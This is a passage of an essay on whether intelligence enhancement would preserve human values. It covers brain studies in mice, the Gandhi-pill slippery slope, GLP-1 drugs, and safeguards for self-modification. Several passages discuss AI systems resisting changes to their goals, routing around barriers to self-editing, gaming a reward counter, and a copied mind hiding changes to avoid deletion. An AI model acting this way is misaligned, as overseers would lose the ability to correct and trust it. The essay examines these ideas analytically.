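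Sympathy can also do harm when it works properly. Byrnes notes that it gives people some motive to put unhappy strangers into experience machines against their will, or to slip antidepressants into their drinks. He thinks most people don't want to do this because the drive for approval usually wins. But he thinks people care most about the approval of those whose reactions could greatly affect them. If ordinary people could neither help nor hurt an enhanced woman, she might care much less what they thought, and their disapproval would then be less likely to keep her from acting on her sympathy in these ways.

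*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises a similar concern about AI systems built with human-like drives. Byrnes has long considered the possibility that honesty and helpfulness in humans depend on a balance of power, which wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence. He also worries that a mind's desires for particular outcomes might eventually override its wish to behave decently. An enhanced person would be much closer in power to other people than a superintelligence would, so the concern applies less to her.

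### Mice with altered brains

No experiment has made an animal vastly more intelligent, but researchers have made mice learn faster. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitors into newborn mice. These cells produce glia, which support neurons and influence their signals. The human cells spread through the forebrain, and the adult mice learned faster than ordinary mice in mazes and in tests that paired a tone or a place with a shock. Mice that received mouse cells instead did not learn faster.

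A mouse that learns to fear a tone faster is applying an old drive to a new object. But Han's team was studying learning, and faster learning in a maze is weak evidence about how an animal would treat its companions.

Adding neurons can have worse effects. In 2014 Wei-Qun Fang and colleagues injected the brains of mouse fetuses with a chemical that made the cortex produce too many neurons in its upper layers. The adult mice showed less interest in other mice and groomed themselves excessively, behaviour that researchers compare to features of autism. Here a change to the learning system was enough to disrupt social behaviour.

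Lei Xing and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2021, when they gave mice ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans. The mice grew a larger neocortex, also with extra upper-layer neurons. They had more flexible memories and were less anxious. But according to the anchoring claim, innate drives such as fear should stay the same.

The two studies added neurons in similar layers by different means, so the details of the method seem to matter a lot. A commenter who had looked into experiments like these concluded that engineers should make small changes to many genes instead of large changes to one or two, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen proposes. He guesses that pushing a child to 15 SD might produce something like the disordered mice, and considers 7 SD safer partly because people at 6 SD probably already exist.

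### Which methods leave the drives alone

| Method | What happens to the steering system | Where values might start to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | It develops from altered genes, like the rest of the brain | Variants chosen for IQ that also affect fear or sociability |
| Gene editing in adults | It has already formed, but the edits may reach it | Unintended changes in steering cells |
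| Electrodes between brain areas | It stays in place | New signals in the cortex that change what sets off each drive |
| Transplanted neurons | It stays in place | New tissue that forms concepts the old cortex never had |
| Emulation | Engineers have to rebuild it in software | Any cell type that they leave out or model badly |

Germline engineering leaves a child with a complete human steering system, but it acts on every cell, including those that make up that system. In 2019, Jakob Grove and colleagues compared the genes of 18,381 autistic people with those of 27,969 others. They found a genetic correlation of about 0.2 between autism and educational attainment, so some of the variants that help people at school also make autism slightly more likely. Autistic people don't have worse values than anyone else, but Byrnes suspects that many of them have a weaker drive to feel liked. If engineers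 chose variants for IQ alone, they might weaken that drive in a generation of enhanced children without noticing.

Enlarging the cortex may also have drawbacks elsewhere in the brain. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) reports that mammals with a relatively large neocortex tend to have a relatively small limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion, smell and memory. Byrnes assigns several of these structures to the learning system, so the finding doesn't show that drives weaken as the cortex grows.

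Emulation is the only method that has to recreate the innate drives. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that scientists understand little about processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and many changes in mood and appetite are far slower. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* describes a researcher there who thinks a wiring diagram isn't enough to simulate a brain, and who wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal behaving.

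Rare cell types make the problem worse. Chen and Macosko point out that some groups in the steering system contain only a few thousand neurons, so a disease could kill 30 percent of one group, enough to cause symptoms, and researchers could miss the loss in an ordinary cell count. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an emulation that modelled 99.999 percent of them correctly would still get 860,000 wrong. These errors might do little harm if they were scattered through the cortex, which has many similar cells, but in the hypothalamus they could wipe out dozens of groups.

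If an emulation lacked the usual human sympathy, its engineers might not find out for a long time. They would probably test it by giving it problems to solve, and it could solve them just as well without sympathy. For its hunger to work as a person's does, the emulation would also need a simulated stomach, or at least the signals a stomach sends.

### How researchers could test the anchoring claim

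Researchers could start with the trapped-rat experiment. They would enlarge the cortex in some rats, leave their littermates unaltered, and confirm that the altered rats learned better. They would then test whether both groups freed trapped companions equally often, and whether the altered rats were quicker to start helping rats of an unfamiliar strain.

A further test would give each rat two levers, one that opened the tube and one that only shut out the trapped rat's cries. If rats help only to stop an unpleasant noise, either lever should satisfy them. If the cleverer rats shut out the cries more often than their littermates did, that would be evidence against the anchoring claim.

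Rats can't have principles, so a better test would use primates, but that raises serious ethical problems. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues reported that marmoset fetuses given the ARHGAP11B gene developed a larger and more folded neocortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, partly because they couldn't foresee how the animals would behave.

Geneticists could run a weaker test on people now. Siblings inherit different variants largely by chance, so they could check whether the sibling with more variants for high IQ is any less kind or honest. With tens of thousands of pairs, they could detect very small effects, but only across the ordinary range of ability.

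Only engineered children could test the claim at 7 SD. With forty of them and forty ordinary children, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in kindness of about 0.63 SD. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD, they would need about 390 children in each group. They would also have to wait about twenty-five years to see what kind of adults the children became.

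## What people do when they can change their own motives

Nobody knows what engineered children would come to want, but adults can already alter some of their own motives with drugs and implants. What they choose or refuse to change is some evidence of whether people protect their values when they can edit them.

### Why a rational agent would protect its goals

In theory, people should protect their motives from change. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to stop its goals from being modified. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them, after which it works against everything it used to want. An agent that can foresee this will resist, because it judges the change by its current goals.

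In the usual illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want anyone to die, and he knows that he would probably kill people if he took it, so he refuses, even though he would be happy about the murders afterwards.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions to his claim that agents will protect their goals from change. An agent might delete part of its goals to save memory, or have an unusual goal that refers to its own stored goals. The exception that matters most for people arises in conflict, where an agent that comes to value revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, gives rivals who know this a reason not to harm it. A shopkeeper who trains himself to fly into a rage at thieves is doing something similar.

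The argument is about what an agent would want, which it may not be able to achieve. An agent that understands itself poorly may change its goals by accident, so Omohundro expects agents to study themselves closely before they alter anything. People have never had a complete description of their own minds to study.

### A million dollars a pill

Gandhi might also lose his pacifism through a series of choices that each seem sensible. In Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be extremely peaceful and the money could save lives, and then he gets the same offer again.

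Suppose Gandhi is willing to let his pacifism fall to 95 percent but no further. After five pills he reaches that limit, but he now cares slightly less about pacifism than he did originally, so he is willing to lose another 5 percent. Alexander's Gandhi eventually rampages through Delhi.

Alexander subtracts one percentage point for each pill. If each pill instead removes 1 percent of the remaining reluctance, the fraction left after n pills is 0.99ⁿ, and half the original reluctance is gone after about 69 pills, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69.

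| Pills taken | Reluctance left if each pill removes one percentage point | Reluctance left if each pill removes 1 percent of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 percent | 95.1 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent | 90.4 percent |
| 69 | 31 percent | 50.0 percent |
| 100 | 0 percent | 36.6 percent |
| 230 | | 9.9 percent |

In the second version he never loses all his reluctance, but that is little comfort to his neighbours.

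Alexander suggests that Gandhi pick a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a conspicuous point when nothing else singles one out. The same method works for a man who starts a computer game at eight and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always seems worth it, so he has to decide beforehand when to stop.

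The oath works only if the pills don't weaken Gandhi's respect for oaths. Relying on the friend is safer, because the friend hasn't taken any pills. Gandhi could also refuse the first pill on the grounds that accepting it commits him to all the rest, as many recovering alcoholics refuse a first drink. That would keep him safe, but he would give up five million dollars he could have taken almost harmlessly.

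Gradual enhancement has the same structure, except that the person gains ability instead of money. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to be slow and modest. But if the enhanced person decides at each stage whether to continue, and each stage shifts her values a little, going slowly won't by itself make her stop.

### People who want to want something else

Omohundro's agent judges everything by one set of goals, but people have conflicting motives and want some of them to be overridden.

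In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who both crave a drug. One hates the craving and wishes it didn't move him, while the other is glad to be an addict and would want the craving back if it began to fade. If a pill could end the craving, the unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse it. Both would be protecting what they care about, although the unwilling addict would do so by changing a powerful motive. Gandhi, who struggled for years against his sexual desires, might have wanted a pill that removed them.

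So the argument about goals still holds in a weaker form, in which people protect the motives they identify with and may willingly give up others. It doesn't clearly predict what a person will do when she is divided about which motives she identifies with, or when she identifies with different ones at different times.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing, but in middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

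Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel bound by the promise she made to her husband when he was young. If he has since become fond of being rich, keeping the promise protects his earlier values from drift. But if he has learned that a moneylender would seize the land from the peasants within a year, his values haven't changed, and he is asking her to help him act on them. The promise would block him in both cases, so somebody still has to work out which one has occurred.

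In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines a person who has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires all say it is wonderful. But the person can't know what it is like without becoming one, and becoming one will also change the person's values. Paul argues that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining and comparing the outcomes, and that choosing to have a first child is similar. She suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

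The philosopher Elizabeth Harman replied that people can rely on what others tell them. A woman who can't imagine motherhood can still learn a lot about it from mothers who resemble her. This works well for prospective parents, who have billions of parents to ask, but less well for people considering enhancement. The first to be enhanced would have nobody to ask, and later ones would be asking people who may approve of their new values only because they now hold them.

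Paul's difficulty also matters less when a person's values concern the world rather than her own experience, because she can judge a change by what she would do after it. She needs to predict her behaviour, perhaps using evidence from animals or earlier volunteers, but she doesn't need to imagine the new state of mind. Gandhi, for example, doesn't need to know what it feels like to be a murderer, because he objects to the deaths.

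### Which traits people would take a drug for

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked young, healthy people about drugs that would improve various traits. In four studies, people were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants thought reflexes and rote memory were the least fundamental of 19 traits. Maths ability and concentration also ranked fairly low, while self-confidence, empathy and kindness ranked highest. People's most common reason for not wanting to take a drug was worry about being authentic.

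This looks like a version of the goal protection that Omohundro described. It would stop most of these people from taking Gandhi's pill, but it would also stop many of them from becoming kinder. It wouldn't protect anyone from a change in values that starts with a change in ability. Cleverness pills would seem harmless to these people because concentration and maths don't feel like part of the self. But greater ability could later alter their kindness by changing their friends, their temptations and the arguments they can think of.

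People's reluctance to change fundamental traits also depended on wording. When an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait, and their preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. Some of them may have reasoned well, since a shy man who has always felt sociable underneath could think a drug for shyness would let him act like himself. But the drug was the same under either slogan, and a company selling one would have reason to use the slogan about enabling.

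Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, found a similar effect among 5,556 American adults. Each read about one invented treatment, such as an implant or a genetic change, that would improve appearance, health or productivity. About 53 percent said they would adopt it. Describing the same change as an enhancement rather than a repair lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as describing the possible side effects as severe rather than mild.

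About 28 percent of those asked about health or productivity said they would refuse however large the benefit. The enhancement wording raised that share by about nine percentage points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5. People who refused outright wrote much more often about moral limits, human nature and dependence. Most of them didn't want to stop others, and only about 6 percent of all participants favoured a ban.

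None of these treatments would directly change what a person wants, so the figures don't measure how many people would edit their motives. But they suggest that people who volunteer for enhancement would be an unusual group. If the people most attached to their current selves decline, the volunteers may also be the least worried when their values start to shift.

People's moral views may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Riis and colleagues found that people who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal but not more willing to take it. *Moral attitudes and willingness to enhance and repair cognition with brain stimulation* (Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues, 2018) found that moral acceptability was related to willingness. That study asked about brain stimulation instead of drugs and, according to Drexel University's *Would You Zap Your Brain to Improve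 Your Memory?*, about using it on other people as well as on oneself.

### Expecting to stay the same

A person who expects to keep her present values will see little need to protect them from change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. People of every age reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the end of history illusion. In one study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago.

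Part of the gap may not be an illusion. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4 out of 7, and thinks that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Her best single guess is 4, so a researcher would record that she predicts no change, even though she is certain she will change. People may also exaggerate how different they used to be. The researchers compared their results with those of adults who had taken a personality test twice, about a decade apart, and concluded that people underestimate future change rather than overestimate past change. But that check covered personality, not values, and it doesn't address the problem with best guesses.

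People probably underestimate how much they will change, though it is hard to say by how much. So if someone enhances herself and her values are different ten years later, she can't easily tell how much they would have changed anyway.

### Electrodes under the patient's control

Controlling a real reward directly is harder than answering a survey about imaginary pills. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and the stimulation also gave her erotic feelings. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Sometimes she begged her relatives to keep the stimulator away from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

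At least on the days when she gave up the stimulator, she resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because she saw what was happening and objected to it. Her relatives could have helped, but they returned the device because she asked for it.

In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a man with electrodes in his brain for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He asked for more current than his symptoms required because he wanted to feel happier, and his doctor refused. Most patients with implants can't raise the current without limit, so these cases don't show how many would want to if they could.

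Omohundro thinks an AI could avoid this trap if its designers specified its goal properly. A chess robot whose goal is the highest possible number in its win counter can simply increase the number, but a robot whose goal is to win games gains nothing by doing so. People can also have goals about the world. A mother who wants her son to recover from an illness wouldn't accept a drug that only made her believe he had. But in Steven Byrnes's model, a reward signal keeps adjusting what she wants, and an electrode can supply that signal directly. Her concern for her son would make her refuse a dial if she knew what it would do to her, but it might not protect her once she started using one.

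The essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, which discusses people with brain-computer implants, compares compulsive self-stimulation to depression, which is also hard for the person in it to escape. It argues that most such states would make enhanced people less capable, and therefore less able to harm others or take over a government. It treats changes that leave people capable, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, as more worrying.

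### Drugs that weaken an appetite

Far more people have changed a motive with a drug. GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), imitate a gut hormone and act partly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes counts as part of the brain's steering system. They make people less hungry, and many users say they no longer think about food constantly. In a November 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one in eight American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug. Some take them only for diabetes, but millions have chosen to weaken their hunger, an innate drive.

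Most of them seem to be doing what Frankfurt's unwilling addict would do. A woman who has wanted to stop snacking for twenty years takes a drug that makes snacks less tempting, and her eating finally matches what she endorses. The man who regretted his bag of Doritos could do the same. This is good evidence for the optimists, because greater power over a motive let people act on a value that the motive had been overriding.

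GLP-1 drugs may also affect cravings that people didn't set out to change. In a nine-week trial reported by Christian Hendershot and colleagues in 2025, 48 people with alcohol use disorder received either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo. Semaglutide reduced craving for alcohol and the amount people drank on drinking days, but not the number of drinking days. It also seemed to reduce smoking among the few smokers in the trial. The same year, Yan Xie and colleagues compared about two million American veterans with diabetes and found fewer alcohol and drug disorders among those taking GLP-1 drugs, though the groups may have differed in other ways. But an earlier trial of a related drug, exenatide, found no overall reduction in heavy drinking.

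A weight-loss drug that also makes people drink less has an unintended effect on what they want, as did the treatment after which the Dutch patient started listening to Johnny Cash. Few people would mind drinking less, but a treatment that can accidentally weaken a desire for wine could presumably also weaken a desire the patient values.

The change is also fairly easy to reverse. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 that about 65 percent of American users without diabetes stopped within a year, often because of cost or side effects. People who stop get hungry again. In January 2026 Sam West and colleagues pooled 37 studies of weight-loss drugs and found that people regained about 0.4 kilograms a month after stopping. So these users get repeated chances to compare life with and without the drug, which someone with transplanted neurons would not.

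But appetite is an easy case, because many people already wish theirs were weaker, and their families usually agree. A drug that made long hours at work feel pleasant would be harder to judge. A young lawyer might take it to keep up with her colleagues, planning to stop when she makes partner, and find two years later that she doesn't miss the friends she no longer sees.

The trials of GLP-1 drugs measured weight, drinking and craving, but not people's values. Many people start these drugs every month, so researchers could ask a few thousand to complete a questionnaire such as the Study of Values before they start. Researchers could then ask them and their relatives again after one year and after five. They would learn whether a change in one drive spreads to a person's wider priorities.

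### Safeguards for changing oneself

A reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggested that, to become more capable safely, a person should replace or add small parts of her mind one at a time, so that each version has mostly the same structure as the last, and never build a new mind from scratch. She should also leave behind an earlier version of herself with the power to examine the new one and undo the change.

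Changing motives in small steps helps only if someone compares the result with the original motives. Suppose a test of kindness can detect a fall of 5 percent or more, and each step reduces kindness by 1 percent. If examiners compare each version with the one before, they will never notice the decline. If they compare it with the original, they will notice at the sixth step, when 94.1 percent is left. So examiners need a record of what the person valued before the first step, and they should not update it as she changes.

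Only an emulated mind can leave an earlier version of itself behind, because it can be copied. The reader admitted that undoing a change might mean deleting the changed copy. If that copy is a person, she may object to being deleted, and she would have a reason to hide anything that might lead to her deletion. The reader said the scheme works much better if each version stays honest with the one examining it, but the change might have affected that honesty too.

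A person with an ordinary brain would need outsiders, such as a spouse or a medical board, in the same role. The doctor who refused to turn up the current shows that this can work while outsiders have control, but Omohundro gives a reason to doubt that it would keep working. He expects an intelligent system to look for ways around any barrier to changing itself. Even a system designed to feel sick at the thought of editing its own code could build another agent to do the editing. An enhanced woman who wanted to keep her new values might also find ways around a board, and nobody can undo germline engineering in an adult.

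Outsiders also face the problem of the nobleman's wife. The same reader suggested a chain of versions of the person, in which a very early version advises an intermediate one, and the intermediate one decides. The intermediate version could follow more of the new person's reasoning, but it would already have changed a little, like Gandhi after five pills. The reader also wanted the rules to stay open to revision, since fixed rules would eventually become a useless formality, but rules that an enhanced person can revise are a weaker safeguard.

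The reader trusted promises more. Someone who has kept a promise to her own disadvantage, expecting no reward, has shown that she can keep a commitment that no longer suits her. A promise can also be more specific than a trait like kindness. A kind person who becomes far more capable might decide that the world would be happier with different people in it, but if she had promised to look after the people now alive, she couldn't replace them without breaking her promise. The essay's author replied that killing people isn't kind, so kindness might not fail in this way.

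Marriage offers some evidence that promises can last through personal change, because spouses often stay loyal while both change a great deal. But they usually change together. A woman who had been enhanced would be promising to care about people who couldn't keep up with her conversation, let alone help with her work, so her promise would have to hold without most of what keeps a marriage going.

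If several people enhance themselves together, they can keep one another company and notice when one of them becomes strange. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* recommends groups partly for this reason, since a lone enhanced person might drift through isolation or through some quirk that nobody challenges. But a close community might all make the same mistakes, as Benson-Tilsen worries, especially if everyone has had the same treatment. The group could reduce this risk by taking turns, with half of them waiting a few years at each stage. Then there would always be people who knew the others well, were nearly as able, and hadn't yet had the latest change.

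Taking turns, keeping a fixed record and leaving the controls with outsiders seem the most useful of these precautions, because none of them relies entirely on the changed person's judgement. But all three take time, and if rivals enhance themselves without waiting, the half whose turn it is to wait will be under pressure to go ahead.

### Whether introspection keeps values stable

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* relies most on a different safeguard, introspection. It claims that value stability grows with it, because people can observe and guide their own minds in ways that AI developers can't with an AI. It therefore calls for implants that regularly convert their signals back into ordinary brain activity, so that the person can still notice what she is thinking. It offers no data for the claim about introspection. It also uses "value stability" to mean roughly a willingness to take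 decisive action that secures time for humanity to reflect, which is narrower than keeping one's values.

Existing evidence gives reason to doubt ordinary introspection. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many gave reasons for the opposite of the view they had just stated.

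Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that students who did better on cognitive tests were just as likely to think themselves less biased than other people, and if anything slightly more likely. But these students were within the normal range of ability, and few had practised examining themselves. Someone with real training and a detailed knowledge of neuroscience might do better, as the essay predicts.

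But introspection would help only if a person noticed that her values had changed, objected to the change, and could reverse it. The hypomanic patients described earlier didn't notice that anything was wrong. The contented lawyer wouldn't object, since she might describe her old ideals accurately and feel no wish to have them back. The woman with the thalamic electrode noticed and objected, but still couldn't stop. The essay itself mentions that depressed people often want to enjoy what they used to enjoy but don't know how.

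Better introspection would therefore help most when a person's considered values are still intact and she can act on them, as a GLP-1 user can, and least when her standards have changed too. The essay's author admitted in the discussion to having no principled way to select people who would be stable in this sense.

### Whose values count once values can be engineered

All these safeguards assume that somebody's original values deserve protection. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, asks what happens to this assumption when one group can engineer the values of another. He imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to give people what they want. The AI discovers that its actions affect what people want, so it could satisfy them either by changing the world or by changing them to be easier to satisfy.

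The argument about Gandhi's pill doesn't rule this out, because the AI keeps its goal of giving people whatever they want. An enhanced group that sincerely wished to serve everyone else would have the same freedom if it ran the schools or chose the next generation's genes.

Dearnaley thinks that if an AI changes what people want by addicting, terrifying or deceiving them, their new wishes clearly shouldn't count, because the AI has damaged those people. He finds genetic engineering harder to judge. He imagines that psychopathy turns out to be mostly genetic and affects 2 to 4 percent of people. The majority might decide to remove the responsible variants from all future children, and after a few generations no psychopaths would be left to object. Dearnaley thinks he would favour this, but it makes him uneasy, because one group would have permanently settled a disagreement about values by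 making sure the other was never born.

He considers several rules for deciding whose values should count. Using the values of people alive just before the change would preserve their prejudices forever. Averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived would give heavy weight to people who had never heard of science or women's rights. Using the values of whoever is alive at the time would let values drift, through steps that each seemed agreeable, until people today would no longer recognise them as human. Averaging over a longer period would only slow this drift.

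He tentatively proposes that engineered values should count only if people with those genes could survive and compete successfully with Stone Age technology. Under this rule, parents couldn't make a child's values count by designing her to love paperclips. But he admits that the rule has odd results. Psychopaths may persist because a few of them can always profit from a trusting majority. If so, new psychopaths could spread through a population that had none, and that population's values would not count. The AI would still have to consider what the missing psychopaths would have wanted, unless engineers also made everyone else good at spotting and resisting them.

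Like Robin Hanson's appeal to cultural survival, the rule also has the weakness that what helps people survive is not always what they would endorse. Dearnaley chose it mainly because it limits how far values can change but still lets them change. He suspects that whether people would rather freeze values or let them change freely depends on temperament, and that about half of people fear the unfamiliar and half like it.

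Parents who engineered a child would face a small version of this choice. They could avoid the genetic variants they knew affected temperament, or they could select for kindness. Either way, the child would probably grow up glad to be who she is, so they couldn't use her approval at thirty to judge whether they had chosen well.
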